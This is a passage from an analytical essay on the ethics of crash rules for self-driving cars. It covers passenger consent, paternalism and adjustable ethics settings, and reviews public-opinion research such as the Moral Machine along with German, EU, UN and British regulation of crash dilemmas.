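In 2017 the gain in safety was still a forecast, but Waymo's crash record since then is much stronger evidence. A ban on human driving based on a record like that would mainly protect people from other people's driving, so it would not be paternalistic, though it could still be wrong. Mill stressed that only harm to others can justify interference, but that such harm does not always justify it. For example, people who lose a job to a better candidate are harmed, and the law rightly does nothing about it. Injuries are much more serious, but lawmakers would still have to weigh them against the loss to people who like to drive or depend on driving, and calling the ban paternalistic does not help them do that.

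### Who has agreed to what

A defender of fixed rules can reply that passengers agree to the rule when they buy the car or get in. If they do, Dworkin's second condition is not met, and Millar's complaint largely disappears. But passengers can agree only to a rule they know about and can reasonably refuse. Someone who accepts the terms of a ride-hailing app at midnight has probably not thought about whether the car should hit a wall to avoid a child. Germany's constitutional court took a similar view when it refused to treat boarding a plane as consent to being shot down.

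Some buyers would probably care about the rule if they knew about it. In the survey by Takaguchi and colleagues, any mandatory setting reduced the number of UK respondents willing to buy a driverless car by 20 per cent. As long as those people can still drive themselves, nobody has overridden their choice. If the law also banned human driving, buying an autonomous car would no longer be evidence of consent, because buyers would have no real alternative.

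Another argument appeals to what people would agree to if they thought clearly. In Dworkin's seat belt example, people know that they care too little about future benefits, so they might agree to a law that makes them wear one. This may justify the law, but the law is still paternalistic because nobody has actually consented. The argument also fits crash rules badly, because a passenger who refuses to die for strangers is not making an obvious mistake about their own interests.

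Passengers cannot always consent for each other. A parent who chooses to have the car sacrifice its occupants also makes that choice for the child in the back seat. The court in British Columbia that would not let parents refuse a routine operation for their son would be unlikely to have let them choose to have him driven into a wall.

People outside the car have an even stronger complaint, since they never agreed to the passenger's setting and usually cannot find out what it is. *On the Limits of the Data Economy* makes a similar point about the information autonomous vehicles collect, arguing that informed consent cannot work for people who do not use the vehicles and that nothing overrides their right not to face a risk. The argument seems at least as strong for crash settings. Pedestrians may have to accept some danger from traffic because they benefit from buses and deliveries, but they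 do not benefit when a stranger chooses to value their lives at a tenth of his own.

*How does the method change what we measure*, a study of traffic dilemmas, suggests that all road users consent to some level of risk depending on what they do. Somebody who steps into the road accepts more risk than somebody who stays on the pavement. This is plausible for the ordinary risks of traffic, but it is much harder to believe that somebody crossing the street, especially a young child, has accepted a private instruction programmed into an approaching car.

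A passenger cannot speak for pedestrians either. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* reports that how people wanted the car to act depended strongly on whether they took the view of a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Pedestrians do not individually consent to either a mandatory rule or a passenger's personal setting. But they can learn what the mandatory rule is, and those old enough can vote for a government that promises to change it.

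### A robotaxi without an owner

Millar's argument doesn't depend on who owns the car, so it also applies to robotaxi passengers. Steve has a claim to the choice because his life is in danger, and so does anyone who books a ride. The commission says that manufacturers and operators are accountable for driverless systems that people use as intended, and a company that has to answer for a crash will want to control the setting. That is understandable, but it doesn't cancel the passenger's claim.

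When a robotaxi drives empty to its next pick-up, the charge of paternalism does not apply, because there is nobody aboard to override or exclude. If the car has to hit one of two pedestrians, all the danger falls on people outside it. Every robotaxi fleet therefore needs at least one rule that no passenger has chosen, and somebody has to be able to defend that rule to the public.

### A default with limits

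Some people doubt that passengers could ever choose without being influenced. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler argue that any way of presenting options makes people more likely to choose some of them, so designers cannot avoid influencing the choice.

This is true of a car's settings menu, which has to list some option first, but that does not give its designer the right to remove the others. Designers also need some authority to steer people's choices. Santoni de Sio and Fossa warn that engineers and manufacturers may end up making personal decisions for others without any right or special competence to do so. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* raises a similar objection to letting a selected group of experts or stakeholders choose a robot's norms, because the robot may then enforce what an authority thinks others should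 do for their own good. In that paper, however, people are free to decide for themselves only when their actions do not harm others, so its objection applies to the care robot but not to a rule that spares pedestrians.

Formosa (2022), in *Autonomous vehicles and ethical settings*, argues for a compromise in which the law fixes the default settings and users have limited control over them. The argument draws on research into how people respond to the way options are presented. Under this compromise, manufacturers would not choose the default, but passengers would still have some say, unlike under a fully mandatory setting.

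The value of the compromise depends on what the limits are. They could let passengers accept more risk for themselves but never shift risk onto others. The default setting on the ethical knob described earlier would give everyone's life a weight of 0.5, and a passenger could lower their own weight but not raise it.

Suppose swerving gives the passenger a 50 per cent risk of death, and staying on course gives a pedestrian a 40 per cent risk. With the default weight of 0.5 for each person, swerving scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and staying on course scores 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The car chooses the lower score, so it stays on course. If the passenger lowers their weight to 0.4, the pedestrian's rises to 0.6. Swerving then scores 0.20 and staying on course 0.24, so the car swerves. The expected number of deaths goes up from 0.4 to 0.5, but the extra risk falls on the passenger, who volunteered for it.

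This version would let Steve save the child in the tunnel, and it would stop passengers from drifting towards selfish settings because the knob would not offer any. It may even satisfy the German commission, which objects to imposing self-sacrifice on people but has less reason to object when they volunteer. Some passengers might well use it. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, a study of moral intuitions in Germany, found that people who imagined themselves as passengers accepted a higher chance of a collision if this made a worse collision less likely for others. The car would have to confirm that everyone aboard was an adult who had agreed, and it could not swerve towards a third person.

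Passengers who want more protection than the default will still feel excluded. Mill's principle supports treating them differently from volunteers, since their choice would endanger other people. A harder problem for Formosa's proposal is that somebody still has to choose the default. Opponents of offsetting lives will object if it minimises deaths, and supporters of harm minimisation will object if it makes the car brake in its lane. The proposal is a good answer to the charge of paternalism and a partial answer to the charge of exclusion, but it hardly answers the charge of moral prescription.

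### What evidence could settle

Some of the dispute is about facts. Lawmakers' stated reasons are usually good evidence of whether they adopted a rule to protect passengers from themselves. A robotaxi company could ask a few thousand passengers what the car would do in the tunnel to find out whether they have meaningfully consented. A trial of adjustable settings would show how many people change the default and whether they understand the result. Better records of crash dilemmas would help show whether a common rule makes most passengers safer or only protects other people by putting passengers at greater risk.

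None of this would determine how much say people should have over a danger they share with a stranger. Two people could agree on every figure and still disagree about the rule. Someone who believes that their life is their own to protect will reject a rule that sends them into a wall, even if it halves the number of deaths, while someone else will think that passengers never had the right to decide alone.

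Evidence cannot settle the charge of moral prescription either, and Mill's principle helps less here than usual. It allows the state to step in when other people are at risk, but in most crash dilemmas somebody else is at risk whichever way the car goes, and the principle does not rank those people. If a parliament refuses to choose, carmakers or passengers will choose instead. Mill trusted majorities more on duties to others than on private conduct, because when people judge conduct that affects others, they consider how it would affect themselves. That gives some support for deciding crash rules democratically, but a country where most voters ride in cars could still choose a rule that is unfair to pedestrians.

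## Does public opinion justify a fixed rule?

A parliament writing a crash rule would want to know what voters thought of it. Researchers have asked the public about crash dilemmas since at least 2014, when readers of a robotics site answered the poll about the tunnel, and have collected tens of millions of answers. Large majorities want cars to save more people rather than fewer. Answers to some other questions, especially whether children should come before the elderly, change with the wording.

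### Approving of a car but not buying it

For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six online surveys of US residents between June and November 2015, years before robotaxis became an ordinary service. They recruited people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them 25 cents each.

In the first survey, 76 per cent of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its only passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The second survey, of 451 people, varied the number of pedestrians from one to 100. Only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger for a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of people saved.

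Respondents were much less keen to own such a car. In the third survey, 259 people rated how likely they would be to buy an autonomous car, on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers, and 19 for a car that would sacrifice the buyer and a family member to save more people. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several crash algorithms. An algorithm that killed the passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for a car they would buy themselves.

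Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. It resembles the prisoner's dilemma that Gogoll and Müller describe, and because the usual remedy for both is a law, the researchers also asked people about legal enforcement. Among 376 people, average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice was highest when an algorithm would save ten lives, at only about 40 out of 100. In the last survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying an autonomous car was 59 without regulation and 21 if the government required cars to minimise casualties.

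In 2015 these respondents thought minimising harm was moral but opposed requiring it by law. A government can't cite the 76 per cent to support a mandatory setting and ignore the opposition to compulsion found in the same research. The figures are also old. Mechanical Turk workers do not necessarily represent the US public, hardly any of them could have ridden in a driverless car, and the researchers warned that the gap between moral approval and support for a law might not last.

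Another early study, *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* (Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues, 2018), found more willingness to make sacrifices. Participants faced a series of dilemmas and showed a "surprisingly high willingness to sacrifice themselves to save others". They also took the victims' age into account and would swerve onto a pavement if this saved more lives. Both preferences conflict with the German ethics commission's rule 9, which forbids distinctions by age and protects uninvolved people.

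### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), by far the largest study, analysed 39.61 million decisions by visitors to a website launched in June 2016. The visitors came from 233 countries and territories. Each session had 13 illustrated dilemmas in which a self-driving car could not avoid killing someone, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. In most dilemmas, staying on course would kill one group of up to five characters and swerving would kill another. The characters included children, doctors, homeless people and pets.

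In one dilemma, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. Swerving kills the car's passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Someone who saves the passengers may care about age, obeying the signal or protecting passengers, and a single answer can't show which. The website varied these features at random so that the researchers could work out how much each one changed the choice on average.

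The results are differences in probability. For age the difference was 0.49, so younger characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than older ones. In a straight choice between young and old, that means the young are spared roughly three times in four. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists all nine figures.

| Preference for sparing | Difference in probability |
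|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 |
| Young over old | 0.49 |
| People crossing legally over jaywalkers | 0.35 |
| Higher over lower social status | 0.35 |
| Fit over less fit | 0.16 |
| Women over men | 0.12 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 |
| Whoever would survive if the car stayed on course | 0.06 |

Almost half a million visitors also gave details such as their age, income, religion and politics. None of these reversed any preference, although some made a preference slightly stronger or weaker.

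Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some French-influenced territories. The preference for saving the young was strongest in the Southern cluster and much weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the other two. Southern respondents also had a weaker preference for saving humans over pets and a strong preference for saving women.

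Some of these differences correlated with economic conditions. Respondents in countries with more unequal incomes favoured high-status characters more strongly, and those in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers.

Awad and colleagues do not want governments to simply adopt the results. Visitors chose to take part, so the sample may not match any country's population. The site also told visitors with certainty who everyone was and who would die, which no car could know. Awad and colleagues hoped the results would prompt governments to consult the public more inclusively. They also warned that officials who refuse to give children priority should expect a "strong backlash" the first time a car sacrifices a child.

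### Adding the option of equal treatment

Visitors to the Moral Machine who thought that gender should not matter could express this only by trying to ignore it in every dilemma. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this limitation affected the results. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain simple questions about how to program cars, each about a single feature such as gender. About half had to choose which group to save, while the others could also choose to have the car treat both groups equally.

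When people had to choose whom to save, their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. For example, 87.7 per cent would save women over men. When they could also choose to treat men and women equally, 97.9 per cent did so. On age, 96.1 per cent saved children when forced to choose, but only 22.2 per cent did so when equal treatment was an option.

The wording may have exaggerated the change, since the equality option was the only one that didn't mention killing. A second study, of 843 Americans, replaced that option with a car that decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8) and status (84.7), though 53.1 per cent now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. In a third study, 89.9 per cent of 993 people chose a car that considered only features of the situation, such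 as the number of people at risk, over one that also considered age, gender and status.

In their published reply, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected that "treat equally" sounds attractive because it does not mention the deaths. One could describe the same policy as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. They pointed out that the second study's less flattering wording had reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions.

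After a session, visitors to the Moral Machine could adjust nine sliders to show how much each feature should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. In unpublished data from 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, most still favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. The most common position for gender, fitness and social status was the midpoint, although visitors had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas.

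The sliders are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Each one started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier choices, and Paulo and colleagues point out that people may not want to contradict choices they have just made. Even so, both methods found that most people do not want cars to choose by gender or status. Their results differ on age, the factor on which the Moral Machine researchers had expected the fiercest public reaction.

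### A disputed figure

In their book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025), Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair suggest that people's preference for saving the larger group may be the book's most important finding. They report that 81.6 per cent of participants in Bigman and Gray's second study wanted to save more lives, and only 17.9 per cent chose equality. Hölzer, whose review is otherwise sympathetic, thinks they reversed the figures. He cites the study's supplementary information and says the error, if confirmed, would undermine a central support of the book's argument.

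The other published evidence favours the book. The 2024 chapter by Paulo and colleagues gives figures from the supplementary tables for both studies. In the first, 60.0 per cent wanted to save more lives and 39.7 per cent chose equality. In the second, 81.6 per cent wanted to save more lives and 17.9 per cent chose equality. Paulo and Kirchmair also co-wrote the chapter, so it is not independent confirmation. But Bigman and Gray describe lawfulness as the "only substantial departure" from the first study. If Hölzer's reading were right, support for equality on the question of numbers would have more than doubled, from 39.7 to 81.6 per cent, and Bigman and Gray could hardly have overlooked that.

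The reply by Awad and colleagues also fits the book's figures. They report that equality was the most common answer to every question except whether to save many people or few, which matches the first study's 60 per cent. A drop in equality answers from 39.7 to 17.9 per cent is 21.8 points, which is also within the range of decreases they found. Hölzer is therefore very probably mistaken, and the preference for saving more lives remains when an equality option is added.

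The preference for saving the larger group still concerns only numbers. Respondents were not asked to imagine that the smaller group was on the pavement, or that it consisted of themselves and a child in the back seat. Bonnefon's respondents also favoured saving the larger group until they thought about which car to buy.

### What people mean by equal

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that respondents mostly want impartiality, meaning that personal characteristics should not influence the decision. Impartiality rules out some reasons for choosing, but a car that must hit either a man or a woman still needs a rule for acting. It could stay on course, choose at random, or alternate, hitting a man in one crash and a woman in the next.

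These rules can produce very different results. In Lin's example, the girl and the old woman both die unless the car swerves towards one of them. Staying on course is impartial but kills both. Choosing at random among the three paths still kills both a third of the time, so the car would need a second rule that first excludes the path that kills two people.

The researchers, now joined by a co-author of the equality experiment, asked 102 people about three dilemmas: a child or an elderly person, a doctor or a homeless person, and a man or a woman. Each dilemma appeared three times, each time with a different impartial rule as the third option. People chose the impartial option 76 per cent of the time when the rule was to stay on course, 67 per cent when it was to choose at random and 61 per cent when it was to alternate. They chose it in 90 per cent of the gender dilemmas and 74 per cent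 of the status dilemmas, but only 41 per cent of the age dilemmas.

The age result differs sharply from Bigman and Gray's.

| How researchers asked about age | Save the young | Impartial or equal option |
|---|---|---|
| No equality option (2020) | 96.1% | not available |
| "Treat equally" (2020, first study) | 22.2% | 77.3% |
| Decide without considering personal features (2020, second study) | 38.8% | 61.1% |
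| A specific impartial rule (2025) | 58.8% | 41.2% |

One plausible explanation is that people like equality in general but hesitate when they read that the car will toss a coin between a child and a pensioner. The researchers also suspect that the wording mattered, though they caution that the studies are hard to compare. A sample of 102 people is too small to establish that a majority would save the child. But a legislator could find a survey showing public support for either policy.

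The study gives some support to a car that brakes in its lane, because staying on course was the most popular impartial rule. But every dilemma in the experiment had one person on each side, so the study doesn't show that people would still prefer staying on course if it killed five people instead of one.

### Small risks in ordinary traffic

For *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl surveyed 1,807 people in Germany in December 2021 about everyday driving rather than situations where someone is certain to die. Each participant saw a self-driving car between two other road users and moved it left or right to where they thought it should drive. A collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved. The chance of a collision was lowest exactly in the middle, and moving closer to either road user raised the risk of hitting them.

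When the two other cars carried different numbers of people, participants on average left more room for the fuller one, even when they imagined themselves in the self-driving car and so accepted a higher risk of dying. Suppose, with invented figures, that a self-driving car in the middle has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a car with five people and the same chance of hitting a car with one, and that any collision kills everyone in both cars. Moving towards the car with one person changes these chances to 0.7 and 1.5 in a million. The passenger's own risk rises from 2 to 2.2 in a million, but expected deaths, including the passenger's, fall from 8 to 7.2 per million such encounters.

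To check that participants understood this trade-off, Krügel and Uhl invited some of them back, and 92 per cent knew that the middle was safest for the passenger. The sacrifice was modest, though. With five people on one side and one on the other, the average position was about eight steps from the middle on a scale of 99, according to the study's regression. Participants gave cyclists slightly more room than a car with one occupant, but the difference was only marginally significant.

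The contrast with the 2015 surveys is encouraging for supporters of risk distribution. People who would refuse to buy a car that might kill them for strangers may accept one that makes their journey very slightly more dangerous. But nobody in the survey had to buy the car or take the risk. According to an earlier draft of *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, 4,104 people took part and more than half failed the control questions. The final sample matched the German population by age, gender and region, but contained only people who had understood a fairly demanding task.

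### From survey answers to a rule

Paulo and Kirchmair think that neither philosophers nor majorities alone should decide how a car behaves. As Hölzer describes it, their method extends "collective reflective equilibrium in practice", a proposal by the ethicists Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane. Their method starts with two kinds of evidence.

Paulo and Kirchmair judge a policy by how well it agrees with both public preferences and the main moral theories. Researchers first remove survey answers that result from bias or poor design. For example, a forced choice with no option to treat people equally would be a reason to distrust a result. Only moral theories that have survived decades of criticism count. If the outcome is unclear, Paulo and Kirchmair use human rights as a tie-breaker, because countries agreed on them through a long political process. Where a survey covers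 only one region, they would use that region's human rights law.

They apply this to whether a car should save the young before the old. The Moral Machine found a strong preference for the young, but 61.1 per cent of participants in Bigman and Gray's second study preferred to ignore age. Ethical theories also disagree. Utilitarianism favours young people because they have more life ahead of them on average, while Kant's ethics forbids distinctions based on personal features. Since neither public opinion nor theory gives a clear answer, they turn to human rights. Most jurisdictions ban age discrimination, so they conclude that the car must not take age into account.

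The conclusion is reasonable, but public opinion did little to produce it. If the 2025 experiment had replaced the 2020 one, a slight majority would have favoured the young, the theories would still have disagreed, and the tie-breaker would have given the same answer. The method doesn't specify how large a majority would prevent a tie. If even 90 per cent could not override the ban on discrimination, human rights would be a veto, and surveying people about age would be unnecessary. Hölzer adds that the tie-breaker may only repeat what Kant's ethics had already contributed rather than add a separate reason.

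Human rights are also less clear about age than this application suggests. The law often gives children special protection, which someone could cite as a reason to save them first.

The method is harder to apply to the number of lives saved. Evidence about public opinion favours saving more lives, as does utilitarianism, but Kantians such as Bracanović object to sacrificing one person for others. Paulo and Kirchmair recommend saving the greater number. Yet if this disagreement between theories counts as a tie, human rights have to break it, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has held that human dignity forbids the state to kill some innocent people to save others. A defender of the method could say that strong public support makes this case clear enough without a tie-breaker. But then the result depends on how much weight public support gets against an objection of principle, and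 Hölzer criticises the book for leaving this largely unspecified.

Other researchers also favour combining public and expert views, an approach that *Goodness behind a wheel* calls "hybrid". Until recently there was little research on what the experts thought. Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025), in *All things equal*, interviewed 46 people who design, deploy or regulate autonomous vehicles, and varied details of two crash scenarios to see what would change their opinions. In a second paper from the interviews, Milford, Elger and Shaw (2025), in *‘That’s just weird’*, report that experts hold humans ultimately responsible for what the cars do in a collision. The experts also thought that a car's decision lacks human qualities such as gut feeling and emotion. That is a reason for people to take responsibility for the rule, but not a reason to choose any particular rule.

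### From what people prefer to what is right

A survey can show what most people want, but not whether they are right to want it. Social status is the clearest example. Visitors to the Moral Machine favoured high-status characters about as strongly as they favoured law-abiding ones, but hardly anyone concludes that cars should hit homeless people first. Hölzer reports that Bonnefon, who helped design the experiment, said the team included status to show the limits of using such results for policy. Bigman and Gray suggest imagining a version that made people choose between Black and white victims. The results might well reveal a racial bias, but nobody would take that as a reason to build the bias into cars.

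Public opinion can still affect whether a rule works in practice. Awad and colleagues argue that ethicists' solutions would be useless if citizens rejected them and kept driving themselves, and a mandate that deters buyers raises the same worry. This gives a government reason to explain an unpopular rule, introduce it slowly or sometimes abandon it, even though unpopularity does not make the rule wrong. To inform these decisions, surveys need to ask what people would buy, ride in or vote for, as Bonnefon's did, and not only what they think is moral.

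Public opinion is also a useful check on theory. If nearly everyone rejects what a theory implies, its supporters should at least look for a mistake. But answers that change when a researcher rewords the third option deserve less weight, which is a reason to rely less on the surveys about age than on those about gender.

### Unrealistic scenarios

Critics have long objected that nobody learns to make moral judgments in situations like those of the Moral Machine, where deaths are certain and information is perfect. Paulo and colleagues offer a partial defence. Thought experiments often rely on the contrast between two similar cases, and an unrealistic feature that both cases share cannot explain why people judge them differently. Hölzer cites a study of two such cases, both far-fetched, in which about 90 per cent of people thought it permissible to switch a trolley towards one person, but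 only about 10 per cent would push a man off a footbridge.

The defence works for finding out which features people care about. It does not help much with setting a car's weights, because people answer differently when outcomes are uncertain, as they did in the experiments by de Melo and colleagues. Krügel and Uhl's participants also seemed more generous when a collision was only possible. A planner needs a figure for how much extra risk to a passenger is acceptable for a given reduction in someone else's, and that figure can't be derived from answers about certain death, however many are collected.

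Hölzer finds the same difficulty in Paulo and Kirchmair's book. When they defend thought experiments, they set probabilities aside as irrelevant to the moral issue, but they tell lawmakers that "probabilities matter". Hölzer wants governments to rely only on studies that reflect what cars can detect and predict. That would exclude most questions about status and age, but not those about speed, distance and the number of people at risk.

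### Majorities and other people's lives

The people who answer a survey are often not the ones who would die under the rule. Taking part in the Moral Machine survey required an internet connection and free time, so homeless people probably made up very few of its respondents, even though respondents were asked whether to spare them. Respondents in more unequal countries also favoured the rich more strongly, so a carmaker that followed local opinion would give poor people the least protection in the places where they were already worst off.

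*Programming away human rights and responsibilities* argues that turning the Moral Machine's findings into rules for cars would violate human dignity and basic principles of human rights law. The argument is convincing for preferences based on status and gender, though Awad and colleagues had not asked governments to adopt those preferences. Paulo and Kirchmair's tie-breaker is meant to prevent such results, and it would do so more reliably by limiting what a majority may decide than by settling close cases.

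Age is less clear-cut than status, because everyone who lives long enough is both young and old at some point. A person who lived their whole life under a rule that favoured the young would benefit from it in childhood and be disadvantaged by it in old age. People who are already old when the rule starts would only be disadvantaged. A majority that includes few of them should not impose that disadvantage on them just because it can.

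A preference for saving more people is easier to defend against this objection because nobody is always in the smaller group, and a person may be alone in one crash and among five in another. But if the rule often sacrifices pedestrians to save people in full cars, or lone drivers to save families, some people will be in the smaller group more often than others. Lawmakers would then need to know who is usually in that group, as well as how many people approve of the rule.

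Krügel and Uhl suggest that a driving algorithm trained on citizens' judgments, perhaps obtained through a popular vote, could embody an "aggregate consensus". They draw on the idea that people may impose a risk on others only if those others have agreed to it. But averaging people's judgments does not mean that they have agreed to the result. If half the voters want cars to leave cyclists one metre and half want two, a car that leaves 1.5 metres follows a rule nobody chose, and the cyclists who wanted two metres have not consented to it. A vote would be a fair way to choose among distances that are all reasonably safe for cyclists, but it could not make an unsafe distance acceptable to them.

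## What the law requires and whether a car can comply

Germany's parliament passed rules for crash dilemmas in 2021, but they don't cover whether a car should hit one person to spare several, the question on which public opinion is clearest. Carmakers still have to decide this when they design the software, which may be unable to detect how many people are in front of the car.

### Germany's Road Traffic Act

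The German rules cover cars that drive without a human driver in an area the authorities have approved, which is roughly level 4. They are in section 1e of the Road Traffic Act. The current text, in the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (2003), includes amendments up to May 2026. It requires a collision-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

1. Its design aims to avoid and reduce harm.
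2. If it cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it takes account of how important each one is and gives human life the highest priority.
3. If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it does not weight them by personal characteristics.

English translations often use "harm" in the last condition, but the German word, *Gefährdung*, means endangerment. The ban therefore applies even when everyone will probably survive. A planner that had to choose between two risky paths would break the ban if it gave a 2 per cent risk to a child more weight than a 2 per cent risk to an adult.

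A decree, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), specifies that a car must avoid a collision if it can do so by emergency braking or by a swerve that endangers nobody. If it can only protect its occupants' lives by endangering people outside, it must not treat protecting those people as less important than protecting its occupants. Kirchmair (2023) explains in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* that this second requirement is known as the "Mercedes rule" because it responds to the 2016 interview about saving the people in the car.

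The Mercedes rule makes a selfish ethics setting illegal in Germany, whether a passenger or a manufacturer chooses it. But its wording doesn't prevent a car from giving pedestrians more protection than its passengers, so a setting that let passengers accept extra risk for themselves might be lawful.

Parliament amended the Act in May 2026. The government's bill (Deutscher Bundestag, *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften*, 2026) allowed driverless cars with an EU type approval on German roads and left the three crash conditions unchanged.

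### Five people or one

Kirchmair, a legal scholar, compares the Act with the 2017 ethics commission's rules. Parliament adopted the commission's aim of reducing harm, its priority for human life and its ban on using personal characteristics. It did not adopt the ban on offsetting lives or require cars to protect as many people as possible.

Suppose a car cannot stop in time, with five people in its lane and one beside it. One company programs its cars to brake in the lane, another to steer towards the one person, and a third to choose at random. No express rule in section 1e clearly forbids any of these. The duty to reduce harm seems to favour steering towards the one person. Yet according to Kirchmair, most German legal scholars read the constitution's guarantee of human dignity as a strict ban on offsetting lives. A company that follows the most natural reading of the Act therefore risks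 violating the constitution as it is usually interpreted.

Kirchmair thinks legislators have to decide whether a car should save the larger group in a crash, because otherwise private companies will. He relies on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life and obliges states to take reasonable precautions against deadly risks. A state that forbids cars to save the larger group lets more people die than necessary, but one that requires it shares responsibility for the deaths in the smaller group, so either policy needs a justification. He concludes that Article 2 neither forbids nor requires saving the larger group, but that the duty to protect life may favour it.

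He also answers the judgment on hijacked aircraft by arguing that shooting down a plane kills particular people almost for certain, whereas a crash rule usually changes probabilities among road users who face similar risks. He finds some support in a case about a Moscow theatre siege, in which Russian forces used gas to overpower hostage-takers and hostages died too. The European Court of Human Rights held that using the gas did not violate the right to life, because the hostages had a real chance of survival.

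The theatre case only partly supports Kirchmair's argument. As he concedes, the gas was also meant to rescue the hostages, but a swerve does nothing for the person it hits. His argument about probabilities is better, though it fits a swerve that gives a bystander a 5 per cent risk of death much more easily than one that gives her a 95 per cent risk. He thinks the duty to protect life might justify even the higher risk.

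### When a car may swerve

EU rules for approving fully automated vehicles, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, have similar gaps. The part Kirchmair quotes requires a car to brake or steer to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions and to "minimise risks" to its occupants and other road users. Like German law, the regulation forbids weighing people by personal characteristics or ranking those outside the car below its occupants. Kirchmair points out that minimising risks can be read as including or excluding steering towards a smaller group.

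The regulation also requires designers to take road users' vulnerability into account. This makes sense if it means giving cyclists more protection than people in cars. But a frail pensioner is more vulnerable than a healthy adult, and a planner that adjusted for that difference would be weighting by a personal characteristic. The rules may change before anyone resolves this conflict. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) reported in February that the European Commission planned targeted changes so that manufacturers could get approval for unlimited series production.

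UN Regulation 157 is more specific. It applies to level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads, where there are no pedestrians or cyclists. Hölzer sets out its conditions for swerving instead of braking, based on a 2022 text:

- The swerve is at least as safe for the occupants and other road users as braking.
- It does not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path.
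- It does not force a vehicle in the target lane to brake unmanageably hard.

Suppose a van carrying five people has stopped on a motorway, and a car behind it cannot brake in time. The car may swerve into the next lane if it is empty, but not if a motorcyclist is in the way, even if hitting the van would probably kill more people. For these systems, the UN regulation therefore determines the choice between five people and one. Hölzer argues that the regulation and the German Act share the aim of minimising harm. They agree in most cases, but here the regulation forbids a swerve that the Act's duty to reduce harm seems to favour.

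A car can check these conditions more easily than whether it is "reducing harm", but it still needs numerical limits. Suppose a driver in the next lane is 20 metres behind the car and travelling 8 metres a second faster. If she takes a second to react, she has 12 metres left and must brake at about 2.7 metres per second squared to avoid a collision. The swerve is lawful if the limit for manageable braking is 3 metres per second squared, but unlawful if it is 2.

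### Britain's careful and competent driver

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 bases its safety standard on human drivers instead of listing rules for crashes. To pass its self-driving test, a vehicle must be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally. Ministers must write a statement of safety principles to guide decisions about what counts as safe enough. They must frame it so that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and so that road safety in Great Britain improves. The government asked for evidence about the principles in June 2025 and planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

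The standard of a careful and competent driver is demanding for ordinary driving. A careful driver slows down beside parked vans, so a car that passes them at full speed fails the standard even if its emergency braking is perfect. The standard is much less useful in a dilemma, because nobody has established what a careful and competent driver does when every option will hurt someone. Most would brake, and some would swerve without thinking.

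Regulators will probably rely partly on statistics. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same US cities. To do better than that, careful drivers would have to crash less than about a fifth as often as the average driver. But a total does not show who was hurt, so a test based only on total deaths could be passed by the fleet in the earlier example, which cut road deaths by 80 per cent but made pedestrians hardly any safer. The safety principles could prevent this by requiring separate results for people outside the car.

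The law gives less guidance on crashes involving Waymo's passengers and the pedestrians around them. In 2023, Kirchmair found no federal or state rule on crash dilemmas in the United States. Arizona, for example, requires a driverless car to reach a stable, low-risk condition if its system fails, but this requirement doesn't address a case where the system is working and two people are in the way.

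### Turning "reduce harm" into numbers

Sütfeld, Bronson and Kirchmair argue that the German and EU rules fail to guide or limit cars "in any meaningful way". Their abstract appears in *Automated Vehicle Regulation Needs to Speak to Code, not to Humans* (2025), an announcement by SAFER, a Swedish traffic safety centre. They examined three traffic scenarios in which ethical, legal and practical demands conflict. Lawmakers write in abstract language for human readers, but a car works with numbers, incomplete information and uncertain predictions. If regulators don't translate the law into numbers, manufacturers will, and private companies will then make decisions about public safety.

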